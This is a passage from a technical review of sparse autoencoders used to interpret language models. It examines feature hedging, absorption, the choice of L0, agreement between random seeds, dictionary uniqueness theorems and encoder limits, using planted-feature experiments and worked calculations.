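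SAE rankings change from one generator to another. An SAE with a hierarchical loss did well on the tree of Bussmann and colleagues and poorly on the one with overlapping siblings. On the much larger benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which combines trees with superposition and correlation, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, while matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data well without learning the features. The studies also used different scores, so the generator may not be the only cause of the reversals. Still, good results on a single tree are poor evidence that a method handles hierarchy in general.

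The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is stronger, because absorption fell by about 90% on Gemma's activations, which nobody designed to suit them. Even so, the first-letter test measures a common parent with many rarer children, where nested prefixes should help most. It provides little evidence about a rare parent whose children are nearly as common, since the SAE could learn all of them in the same prefix.

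Plascencia describes two newer designs for learning the tree itself. Luo and colleagues learn latents together with the links between parents and children, which produces a forest of small trees. Cao and colleagues also build a tree over the latents, but they argue that a parent being active whenever its child is active does not establish a real hierarchy, and they add a condition on reconstruction. For example, a latent that is active on almost every sample would qualify as the parent of nearly any other latent. Absorption causes the opposite error. In an absorbed dictionary, the animal latent is inactive whenever the dog latent is active, so a search for parents among the latents of an ordinary SAE would fail to identify animal as the parent of dog.

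## Correlated features with too few latents or too few active latents

The sparsity penalty can explain much of the merging described so far, but an SAE with no penalty can mix features too. If it can't represent everything in a sample, it can lower its squared error by using the latent for one feature to also represent part of another that often occurs with it. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect and studied it in SAEs with fewer latents than features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) then found that an SAE with enough latents mixes features in much the same way if too few of them can be active at once.

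### The best single latent for two features

Suppose f₁ and f₂ are orthogonal and have a coefficient of 1 when present, with f₁ occurring in 40% of samples and f₂ in 20%. The SAE has one latent with decoder direction d, plus a bias b. Every reconstruction has the form b + zd, whatever the encoder does, so all reconstructions lie on one line. The line with the lowest squared error passes through the mean of the data in the direction of greatest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

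The variances are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for f₁ and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for f₂. If the features are independent, their covariance is 0 and the best direction is exactly f₁. If f₂ occurs only with f₁, both are present in 20% of samples instead of the 8% expected by chance, so their covariance is 0.12. The angle θ between the best direction and f₁ is then given by

tan 2θ = 2 × covariance / (variance of f₁ − variance of f₂) = 0.24 / 0.08 = 3

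This makes θ about 36 degrees, so the latent has a cosine of 0.81 with f₁ and 0.58 with f₂. Its squared error is 0.074, compared with 0.16 for a latent pointing exactly along f₁. A ReLU encoder can produce the required activations and still leave the latent off when both features are absent.

The formula also shows that hedging doesn't need a strong correlation. If f₁ and f₂ are equally common, the denominator is zero, and any positive correlation, however weak, puts the best direction halfway between them. A weak negative correlation puts it halfway between f₁ and the opposite of f₂.

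### Four kinds of dependence

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on two orthogonal features, f₁ and f₂, in 50 dimensions. Feature f₁ was present in 25% of samples, and they varied how often f₂ occurred with and without it. The last column below gives the result of applying the formula above to their frequencies, ignoring the L1 penalty.

| Dependence | Rate of f₂ when f₁ is present | Rate of f₂ when f₁ is absent | What the latent learned | Predicted lean toward f₂ |
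|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ alone | 0° |
| f₂ only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ plus some f₂ | 14° |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂, under a weak penalty | 13° |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ minus some f₂ | −21° |

The prediction fits the reported numbers well. When f₂ occurred only with f₁, the latent's cosine with f₂ was about a quarter of its cosine with f₁, which matches the tangent of 14 degrees (0.25). In the independent run, the bias learned f₂ at a strength of 0.2, which is how often f₂ occurred. The calculation predicts this too, because the best line passes through the mean. The correlations in the last two rows are only 0.13 and −0.11.

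A stronger L1 penalty helped only with the positive correlation, where hedging disappeared at an L1 coefficient of 0.1 but not at 0.001. A latent that contains a positive amount of f₂ activates slightly on samples with f₂ alone, and the penalty discourages this activation. The penalty does little to remove the mixture if f₂ never occurs alone, because there are no such samples, or if the latent contains a negative amount of f₂, because those samples don't activate it.

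As a control, the team gave the SAE a second latent. With the weak penalty, the SAE then recovered both features exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. The mixing in the one-latent runs therefore came from the shortage of latents. When f₂ occurs only with f₁, a second latent leads to absorption instead, as described in the previous section.

### Adding latents to a language model's SAE

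To look for hedging where the features are unknown, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents and trained it further. They also trained a copy further without adding latents. If an old latent had been representing part of a missing feature, it should stop representing that part once a new latent represents the feature. The hedging degree measures how much the old latents' decoder directions differ between the two SAEs within the space spanned by the new latents, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions. They compared decoders because absorption changes a parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

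On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, and it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. The trend is partly a result of how hedging is measured, because adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE with 128 latents by 50% but one with 65,536 by only 0.1%. Random directions may also be too easy a baseline, because trained latents tend to point in directions where activations vary most, and old latents might move in those directions during further training anyway.

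In one example, the team added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to respond to links to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mostly in such links. Hedging predicts this kind of change, since "rel" can introduce several things, including stylesheets.

### Balancing hedging against absorption

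Hedging is a particular problem for Matryoshka SAEs because each short prefix acts as a narrow SAE. The nested losses that discourage absorption therefore also encourage a parent latent to include part of its child.

Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they predicted where Matryoshka SAEs would lose child latents. They assume that a one-latent prefix points along the parent, and acknowledge that this requires an extra assumption about centering, symmetry or training. Centering alone isn't enough if the parent's K children occur independently and equally often. The best single direction then has a cosine similarity of √(K/(K + α²)) with the parent, where α is the strength of each child's own direction. With α = 1, that is 0.82 for two children and 0.97 for sixteen.

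Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the parent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative amount. They proposed a balance Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies the loss of each prefix by a weight β so that the two effects can cancel. They tested it on four orthogonal features, with a parent present in 25% of samples and three children that each occurred in 15% of the parent's samples. The SAE had four latents, and its one short prefix contained only the first. The SAE showed absorption with β = 0, and it showed hedging when only the prefix loss trained the first latent. At β = 0.25 the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE was almost perfect.

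The test was favorable because the team started training from the correct dictionary and chose β by comparing the latents with the planted features. Given that starting point, the result only shows that training stays near the correct dictionary, not that training would find it. When the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's samples, no single β suited all three. The best compromise was about 0.17, which left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one.

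On Gemma 2 2B, the team used five prefixes and weighted each one 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. Over ten seeds, the resulting SAEs scored better than either ordinary SAEs or standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents predict a property of the text. However, the best weights differed between two tests of concept removal that should measure nearly the same thing, and the team couldn't explain why.

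### Enough latents, but too few active

In *Sparse but Wrong*, the SAE usually has one latent for every feature, and only its L0 is wrong. Suppose a sample contains f₁ and f₂, both with a coefficient of 1, but the SAE can use only one latent. A latent along f₁ leaves a squared error of 1. Tilting the latent toward f₂ by an angle φ reduces the error to 1 − sin 2φ, which is about 2φ lower when φ is small. On a sample containing f₁ alone, the same tilt adds an error of only about φ². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, however rarely the two features occur together.

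Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example in which f₁ occurs alone in 40% of samples and with f₂ in another 40%. The correct latent has an average error of 0.4, while one that mixes f₁ and f₂ in the ratio 3:2 has an average error of 0.154. They also prove that, if features are orthogonal and some samples contain more of them than the number of latents a TopK SAE can use at once, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the squared error. The proof assumes that the SAE has no biases and uses the same directions to encode and decode. Under these conditions, training would move away from the correct dictionary even if it started there.

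They tested this with five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each present in 40% of samples, so that two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then initialized another SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4, the added component was negative, and when there was no correlation, the latents did not mix features. Mixing increased as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

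The proof doesn't fully explain these results. Because the coefficients in it are always positive, it implies that a latent will include a positive component of any feature it occurs with, even if the two are independent or negatively correlated. The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, probably accounts for the difference. A trained bias supplies the average amount of each feature that the latents miss. Mixing a feature into a latent then helps only if the missing amount rises or falls with the latent's activation, so the mixture has the same sign as the correlation.

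The larger test used the 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions described earlier, of which 11 were active on average. (The published frequencies, which fall steadily from 0.345 to 0.05, add up to only 9.9. A top frequency of 0.385 would give about 11, so 0.345 may be a misprint.) With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for common features were especially bad.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with the correct dictionary and restricted it to the same L0 of 5. Over 100,000 samples, its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The comparison slightly favors the trained SAE, because the one they built has no bias to make up for missing features. A rough calculation suggests that the best bias would remove only about 0.6 of the 2.15 difference, so most of the trained SAE's advantage seems to come from mixing.

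### Too many active latents

An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents in the 50-feature test, though probably for a different reason, and many latents were still correct. Once the SAE can use enough latents, the correct dictionary reconstructs the data almost perfectly, but other dictionaries may do so as well. Minimizing squared error then does little to favor the correct dictionary, but it doesn't favor incorrect ones either.

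An experiment that changed L0 during training supports this explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both gradually to 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained them at 11 for another 5,000. The SAE that started too high learned the correct features, but the one that started too low still had many incorrect latents at the end, probably because it had reached a local minimum that was hard to leave. Starting high and lowering L0 is therefore safer than the reverse when the right L0 is unknown.

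### How hedging differs from absorption

Hedging and absorption both produce latents that contain more than one feature, but they have different causes, and remedies for one can make the other worse.

| | Absorption | Hedging from too few latents | Mixing from too low an L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | Sparsity | Squared error | Squared error under a limit on active latents |
| Dependence between features | One occurs only, or nearly only, with the other | Any correlation | Any correlation, in the experiments |
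| Sign of the mixture | Negative in the parent's encoder, positive in the child's decoder | Same as the correlation | Same as the correlation |
| Effect of adding latents | Usually worse | Better | No help unless L0 rises too |

The last entry follows from a test in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE 25 latents for the 50 features. They expected it to represent the 25 most common features, of which an average of 7.6 were active. Its latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, although they still contained parts of the rarer features because the SAE was too narrow. Doubling the number of latents raises the right L0 from 7.6 to 11. Widening the SAE without changing its L0 would therefore reduce the mixing caused by too few latents but introduce mixing caused by too few active latents.

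The categories overlap, since a limit on L0 can also cause absorption, as it did in the BatchTopK test in the previous section. In the example where the 3:2 mixture had an error of 0.154, the absorbed dictionary would have no error.

### Choosing L0 without the true dictionary

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of the right L0 in the decoder itself. They compute the cosine between every pair of decoder directions and average the absolute values:

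c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions should be more similar. For example, suppose all the features are orthogonal, and each latent points mostly along its own feature but has a component γ along a shared one. Each pair of latents then has a cosine of γ², whereas the cosine would be 0 in a correct dictionary.

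On the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11, averaged over five seeds. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the features were in 40 dimensions, where they can't all be orthogonal. c_dec also worked for JumpReLU SAEs, whose L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalties. For the SAE with 25 latents, c_dec was lowest near an L0 of 7.6. Those latents were still impure, so a minimum in c_dec shows at most the best L0 for a given width, not that the dictionary is correct.

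A low c_dec also doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct, because an incorrect dictionary can have the same c_dec as the correct one. In the colour and shape experiment, the latents represented pairs, but the angles between them were the same as those between the planted features. Light mixing also barely changes c_dec, which depends on γ². Random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.0166, and giving every latent a shared component of γ = 0.1 would raise this only to about 0.0185.

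Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing on over 100 tasks worked best at about the same L0. In Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, but in the first Gemma layer they tested, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. In another Gemma layer, the minimum was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the publicly available SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

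The agreement with sparse probing is encouraging but indirect evidence about the number of active features. A higher L0 could also help probing simply because more latents carry information about each token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. They also found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, no single average L0 suits the whole dictionary, at least for BatchTopK, which applies the same threshold to every latent. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise c_dec, which worked very well on planted features but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

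The right L0 and the right number of latents don't guarantee recovery. BatchTopK failed on equally frequent features despite having both, and Korznikov and colleagues saw JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs fail in the same test. The features were independent, so neither correlation nor a shortage of latents can explain these failures. Korznikov and colleagues also object that earlier synthetic tests used about two features per dimension, while theirs used 32. The main test in *Sparse but Wrong* used half a feature per dimension, so its exact recovery at an L0 of 11 may not carry over to data with many more features per dimension.

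### Comparing SAEs by reconstruction at a given L0

Researchers often compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the type with the lowest curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this plot for trained SAEs and the correct dictionary on their 50-feature data. The correct dictionary had the higher error below an L0 of 11. Someone using the plot to choose in that range would pick the trained SAEs, even those at the lowest L0, whose latents looked almost nothing like the features.

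The problem affects only the part of the plot where L0 is too low for the number of active features. At higher L0, the correct dictionary reconstructs these data well and no longer does worse than one that mixes features. But it's hard to know whether a language model's SAE is in the affected part. If Gemma 2 2B needs an L0 of about 200, as estimated, then all comparisons at an L0 below 100 are in the range where better reconstruction can come from mixing features.

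The same conflict appears in *SynthSAEBench*, where the recommended SAE has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because SAEs on language models probably have too few latents as well. They found that stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for most types of SAE but made their latents slightly worse at detecting features.

SAEs that reconstruct equally well can also differ in other ways. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard BatchTopK SAE with two versions whose encoders use cosine similarity, which reduces the effect of the activation vector's length. All three reconstructed equally well, but when a probe could use only one latent, the standard SAE scored 0.667 and the cosine versions scored 0.808 and 0.813. The three scored nearly the same, however, on a test of how accurately written descriptions of latents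 predicted when they would activate.

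## The same data fitted with different random seeds

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. Two SAEs with the same design and data can learn different dictionaries just because their seeds differ. On a language model, researchers can measure how well two runs agree but not whether either is right. They may therefore treat agreement as a sign of success, as the 2022 team did when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. With planted features, an experimenter can also compare each run with the true dictionary, and so test whether runs that agree tend to be right.

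### When two runs make the same mistake

Suppose that one latent from each run has a cosine of c with the same feature f. Each latent is then part feature and part error:

d = c f + √(1 − c²) e

Here e is a direction of length one at right angles to f. If s is the cosine between the two runs' errors, the cosine between the two latents is

agreement = c² + (1 − c²)s

If the two runs' errors are unrelated, the cosine s between them is close to 0 in a space with many dimensions, so two latents that each have a cosine of 0.9 with the feature have a cosine of only about 0.81 with each other. If both runs make the same error, s is 1 and the cosine between the latents is also 1, however small their cosine c with the feature is.

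Composed latents are errors of this kind, because a training loss that favors the sum of two features does so for every seed. In one experiment covered later, all twenty seeds reached the same wrong solution. If an SAE has as many latents as there are features, poor agreement between two runs shows that at least one is wrong, but both can be wrong even when they agree well.

### As many latents as features

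Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs. They measure it as the MCC, the one-to-one matching score, between two learned dictionaries. On planted data they also compute the MCC between each learned dictionary and the true one, called recovery here.

Their first test is the one mentioned earlier, in which TopK recovered 16 features in 8 dimensions almost perfectly and a standard SAE, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, did barely better than chance. Each of the 50,000 samples contained three features. Across five seeds, agreement between runs rose with recovery during training, and the two measures ended at similar values. So the TopK runs agreed because they had found the features, while the standard SAE's runs had found little and had little in common.

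The comparison may have been unfair to the standard SAE. The coefficients came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative. A ReLU latent can't have a negative activation, so a standard SAE would need two latents per feature, or 32 in total, but it had only 16. In their theoretical analysis, Song and colleagues use a TopK encoder that keeps negative activations. If they used the same encoder in the experiment, TopK needed only one latent per feature.

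### Too many latents or too few

The same team then gave TopK SAEs the wrong number of latents, with eight features active in each sample.

| Features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, the SAEs recovered the features well but agreed much less with each other. Song and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates. Several latents in each run resemble the same feature, and which of them get matched varies from run to run. Recovery also counts only the 80 latents that best match the features, while agreement counts all 160. If those 80 agree at about 0.90 (0.95 squared), the other 80 need to average only 0.64 for overall agreement to be 0.77. Runs with an oversized dictionary can therefore have low agreement even if every run found all the features.

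With too few latents, both scores fell, and Song and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement tracks recovery. But a recovery of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks, because they list 20 dimensions for closely related runs, and with 800 random features in 20 dimensions, almost any latent has a feature nearby. By a rough calculation, 80 random latents would score about 0.67 on recovery, and two random dictionaries of that size would score a little over 0.5 on agreement.

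A follow-up by Song and colleagues shows that the recovery score means little here. They divided the 800 features into equal groups and drew all eight active features in each sample from a single group.

| Groups | Features per group | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.747 | 0.634 |
| 50 | 16 | 0.740 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

Agreement rose steadily while recovery stayed the same, so a researcher who saw only agreement would think the SAEs were improving. In the last row, each group has eight features and each sample has eight active, so the features in a group always occur together. Their coefficients are independent draws from the same normal distribution. Rotating the eight coefficients leaves their distribution unchanged, so infinitely many other sets of eight directions would produce the same data. No method could identify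 the planted directions, yet recovery was as high as in the other rows and agreement was highest.

### Common and rare features

To imitate the unequal frequencies of language, Song and colleagues used ten groups of 80 features and made each group's frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The most common group supplied 34% of the samples and the rarest 3.4%. The SAEs again had 80 latents, and the number assigned to each group was roughly proportional to that group's frequency raised to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group got about 36 latents and the rarest fewer than two.

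The autoencoders recovered features in common groups better, and latents that activated more often tended to agree better between runs. The second effect was weak or absent when the frequencies were most unequal. Song and colleagues' explanation is that common groups can get at least as many latents as they have features, while rare groups get too few. In this experiment, however, even the most common group had fewer than half as many latents as features, so the test compares a moderate shortage with a severe one.

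A much larger test also used 400,000 features in 50,000 groups. The link between frequency and agreement grew stronger as the SAE's width increased from 80 to 10,000 latents. But each group again had eight features, all active together, so the agreement can't be due to the SAEs finding individual planted features.

The link with frequency also appears in a language model, Pythia-160M. Between TopK SAEs trained on its activations, the rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches, and the most common ones 0.96. Overall agreement on that model was 0.82 for TopK, 0.77 for BatchTopK, 0.74 for Gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly), 0.63 for Matryoshka SAEs, 0.49 for JumpReLU and 0.47 for the standard SAE. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fourth here but recovered features best on the large synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, so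 this ranking shouldn't be read as a ranking by recovery.

The ranking is not settled either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B and found that different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. In their tests, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite.

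### Training SAEs to agree

If correct latents are more likely than wrong ones to appear in several runs, encouraging SAEs to resemble each other during training might improve them. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*. As in the 2022 experiment, they planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, with coefficients between 0 and 1. They divided the features into 12 groups to create correlations.

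They describe the groups inconsistently. They say that each sample draws three features from one group, but also that 36 features are active, which would fit three from each of the 12 groups. If each sample draws from only one group, features in the same group tend to occur together, and their TopK SAEs, which used 36 latents per sample, had twelve times as many active latents as there were active features. If each sample draws from all 12 groups, features in the same group occur together slightly less often than they would by chance, because only three can be active at once. It is therefore unclear what kind of correlation the experiment tests.

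The team first trained two ordinary SAEs with 512 latents each and paired their latents. Latents that agreed better between the SAEs tended to lie closer to a planted feature, with a correlation of 0.625, so agreement accounted for about 39% of the variation in how well latents matched features.

Part of the rest came from about 15 latents in each SAE that closely matched latents in the other SAE but didn't match any feature. Chance matches would have a cosine similarity of about 0.19, so training must have moved these latents to similar places in both runs. They were rarely active, so a researcher could filter out many of them by activation frequency.

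Some seeds produced about 5 of these latents instead of 15, and none produced a number in between. Marks and colleagues could often recognise the worse seeds within 100 training steps because some latents were consistently inactive. Restarting those runs with new weights raised the correlation from 0.625 to 0.668.

They then trained two SAEs side by side and added a penalty for disagreement. For N SAEs, the penalty is

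α × average over all pairs of (1 − MMCS between the two dictionaries)

SAEs trained with both the restarts and the penalty recovered more of the planted features than an ordinary SAE did, and the group of shared wrong latents disappeared. The restarts may account for much of the improvement, since adding the penalty to them changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%.

The penalty is zero whenever the SAEs have identical dictionaries, even if they are wrong. It can help when wrong latents differ between runs, but it cannot correct an error that all runs share. It also makes agreement between the SAEs useless as a check afterwards, because the penalty causes some of that agreement. A researcher would need to compare them with another SAE trained separately.

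The team also trained five SAEs together on GPT-2 activations, each with a different number of active latents. Reconstruction improved for the three sparsest SAEs and got slightly worse for the other two. These results don't show whether any of the directions were more accurate.

### What the uniqueness theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, only one dictionary can fit the data. In the simplest case, each sample has one active feature and so lies along that feature's direction. Any dictionary that reconstructs every sample exactly with one latent must then have a latent in each feature's direction. If there are as many latents as features, each latent must match a different feature.

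*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) extended this to k active features. It requires that no two combinations of at most k features produce the same sample, which is called the spark condition. Randomly chosen features almost always satisfy it if there are at least 2k dimensions. Under this condition, and given enough varied samples, any dictionary of the right size that reconstructs every sample exactly with at most k latents must be the true one, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

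One version of the theorem requires k + 1 random samples of every possible combination of k features, which is a problem in practice. For 16 features with three active, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 samples are enough. For 80 features with eight active, the theorem requires about 260 billion. Fewer samples may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, allowed for noise. They proved that if the reconstruction error is small enough on every sample, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. Their theorem also covers dictionaries that are too large. It uses a set of feature combinations in which each feature appears r times, and with N features and M latents it guarantees the recovery of at least

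N − (r − 1)(M − N)

features. When several features are active at once, r must be at least 2. In the best case, an SAE with 100 latents for 80 features is sure to contain 60 of them, and one with 160 latents has no guarantee at all. The recovery of 0.95 that Song and colleagues reported for 160 latents is therefore better than the theorem promises.

These theorems concern dictionaries that fit the data almost perfectly, but don't cover how to find one. The local-minimum theorem of Gribonval and Schnass, described earlier, is closer to what happens in training, but it doesn't imply that every seed leads to the true dictionary.

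Song and colleagues apply the theorem of Hillar and Sommer to TopK SAEs. They argue that the training objective pushes an SAE towards the theorem's conditions, including what they call the round-trip property, which requires the encoder to recover any k activations exactly from the vector the decoder makes from them. An ordinary TopK encoder can't do this when there are more latents than dimensions and k is at least 2. Each latent would have to respond only to its own decoder direction, so the product of the encoder and decoder matrices would have to be the identity matrix. With M latents in n dimensions, that product has a rank of at most n, while the identity matrix has a rank of M. In superposition, a trained SAE can therefore satisfy the condition only approximately, and their proof doesn't cover approximate cases.

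The theorem also doesn't cover one of their experiments. To test what happens when an SAE uses the wrong number of active latents, they planted 40 features in 8 dimensions, with 8 active per sample. Recovery was best when the SAE also used 8, and it fell faster below 8 than above. But any 8 linearly independent directions can reconstruct every point in 8 dimensions, so the spark condition fails and exact reconstruction doesn't identify the planted features. The experiment therefore only weakly supports their advice to choose the number of active latents by looking for high agreement.

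Even if the seed made no difference, a sparse autoencoder might not recover the planted features. Dorrell shows that the L1 problem can be rewritten so that, for an extremely wide dictionary, every local minimum is also a global one. The dictionary would need about n²/2 latents for n samples, or 1.25 billion for 50,000 samples. At that width, a bad starting point would no longer be an obstacle, but the best dictionary would be the endlessly split one described earlier.

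### Which features should reappear

An SAE on a language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features, a case the theorems above don't cover. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a result for such dictionaries, assuming that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, that any two features sometimes occur apart, and that the dictionary uses the right number of active latents.

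Let T(M) be the sum of the frequencies of all features except the M most common. If a dictionary with M latents has an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it must contain a close match for every feature whose frequency is at least

C × T(M)

The constant C depends on how close the match must be, but not on M. The result holds for any seed, so all runs that reach a low enough error must share these common features, though they may differ on the rest. This would explain why frequent latents agree better between runs. In this situation, agreement does indicate true features.

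The guarantee is fairly weak, however. If a feature's frequency is proportional to the inverse square of its rank, the number of features that a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of its width. Peng and colleagues report that simulations recovered a much larger share. The theorem is compatible with feature hedging, because its guarantee applies only when the features left out are rare enough compared with the one to be recovered.

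The team tested the theory on two text embedding models by changing the size of the SAE or its training data, but not the seed. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70% of the directions had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. The SAEs' directions are thus much more stable than principal components, which simply follow the variance, but composed latents that every SAE learned would pass the same tests.

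Features with parents and children complicate any comparison of directions. If a and b are the coefficients of animal and dog, the same sample can be written in many ways:

a f_A + b f_B = (a + λb) f_A + b(f_B − λf_A)

For any positive λ, the second version has the same number of active latents as the first, and they turn on for the same samples. But if λ is 1 and the features are orthogonal, the dog latents in the two versions have a cosine of only 0.71. So two runs could detect animals and dogs equally well and still appear different when their latents are compared by cosine. Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee only that a large enough dictionary has latents that are active when the parent and child features are, not that those latents point in the planted directions.

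## Separating a bad dictionary from a bad encoder

An SAE learns a dictionary and computes a code for each sample. As the three-arrow example showed, it can compute the wrong code even when its dictionary directions are perfect. In planted data, researchers know the true directions and coefficients, so they can score the dictionary and the codes separately. They can also give an SAE the correct dictionary and test its codes, or give it the correct codes and test the dictionary it learns.

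O'Neill and colleagues used planted data to study the amortisation gap, which is the difference between the codes (sets of activations) that an encoder produces and the best sparse codes for the same samples. An amortised method trains an encoder once and then applies it to every sample, which takes less computation per sample than solving a new optimisation problem each time. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a standard SAE encoder is not expressive enough when there are more features than dimensions.

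### Why one linear step is not enough

Suppose that the dictionary is correct and coefficients are never negative. Let wᵢ be the encoder direction of the latent for feature i, and ignore biases for now. When fᵢ is present alone with a coefficient of 1, its latent should activate at 1, so

wᵢ · fᵢ = 1

If another feature fⱼ is also present with a coefficient of 1, the latent should still activate at 1:

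wᵢ · fᵢ + wᵢ · fⱼ = 1

Therefore wᵢ · fⱼ must be 0 for every other feature. ReLU doesn't remove this requirement, because it leaves positive values unchanged. For all N latents to work, the matrix of products between encoder directions and features would have to be the identity. In superposition its rank is too low for that, which is also why a TopK encoder can't have the round-trip property. Adding biases doesn't fix the rank problem.

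With the three arrows in two dimensions, the encoder direction for f₁ would have to be at right angles to both f₂ and f₃. These point in different directions in the plane, so the only such vector is zero, which can't detect f₁.

The error can be fairly small, though. Suppose every coefficient is 0 or 1 and each sample has one or two active features. An encoder direction of 0.8f₁ with a bias of 0.4 then gives an activation of 1.2 when f₁ is alone and 0.8 when it appears with another feature. The latent stays off whenever f₁ is absent, so it detects f₁ perfectly but gets its strength wrong by 20%. Detection also fails once coefficients vary. For example, f₂ alone with a coefficient of 0.5 activates the latent for f₁ at 0.2.

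O'Neill and colleagues also allow negative coefficients but require the encoder to recover only their absolute values, so a coefficient of −1 should produce an activation of 1, just as a coefficient of 1 does. For that to happen, wᵢ · fᵢ would have to be both 1 and −1. One ReLU latent per feature can't do this even when all the features are at right angles, so the argument about rank matters mainly for positive coefficients.

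The theorem rules out an encoder that is exactly right on every possible sparse code, but it does not give the size of the typical error. Earlier proofs showed that a one-step encoder can identify the active features with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible.

### Finding the codes by repeated correction

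Iterative sparse coding avoids the limit by revising its codes many times. With a fixed dictionary and nonnegative codes, one common version repeats this update:

z ← max(0, z + η(W_decᵀ(x − W_dec z) − λ))

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of the L1 penalty. Each round reconstructs the sample from the current codes, measures how well each latent's direction matches the remaining error, and adjusts all the activations together. For a fixed dictionary and a small enough η, the L1 objective converges to its lowest possible value.

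For the sample f₁ + f₂ from the three-arrow example, with η = 2/3 and a negligible penalty, the activations of the first two latents start at zero and are 0.33, 0.56 and 0.70 after the first three rounds. After ten rounds, they are within 2% of the correct value of 1. The third latent stays at zero. A single pass can't do this because the overlap between f₁ and f₂ makes each look weaker than it is, and later rounds correct for the overlap.

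The method can also learn a dictionary by updating the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. O'Neill and colleagues used gradient descent on the codes and the dictionary together.

They compared this method with a standard SAE and with an SAE whose encoder had a hidden layer. They also tested inference-time optimisation, which trains an SAE as usual to learn the dictionary, then replaces its encoder with an iterative method.

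The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need per sample. By the paper's formulas, encoding and reconstructing one sample of the main dataset takes 528 arithmetic operations with the standard SAE, 1,840 with an encoder that has 32 hidden units, and 12,816 with one that has 256. Each round of inference-time optimisation takes 704, so 100 rounds take over 130 times as many operations as the SAE.

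### With and without the true dictionary

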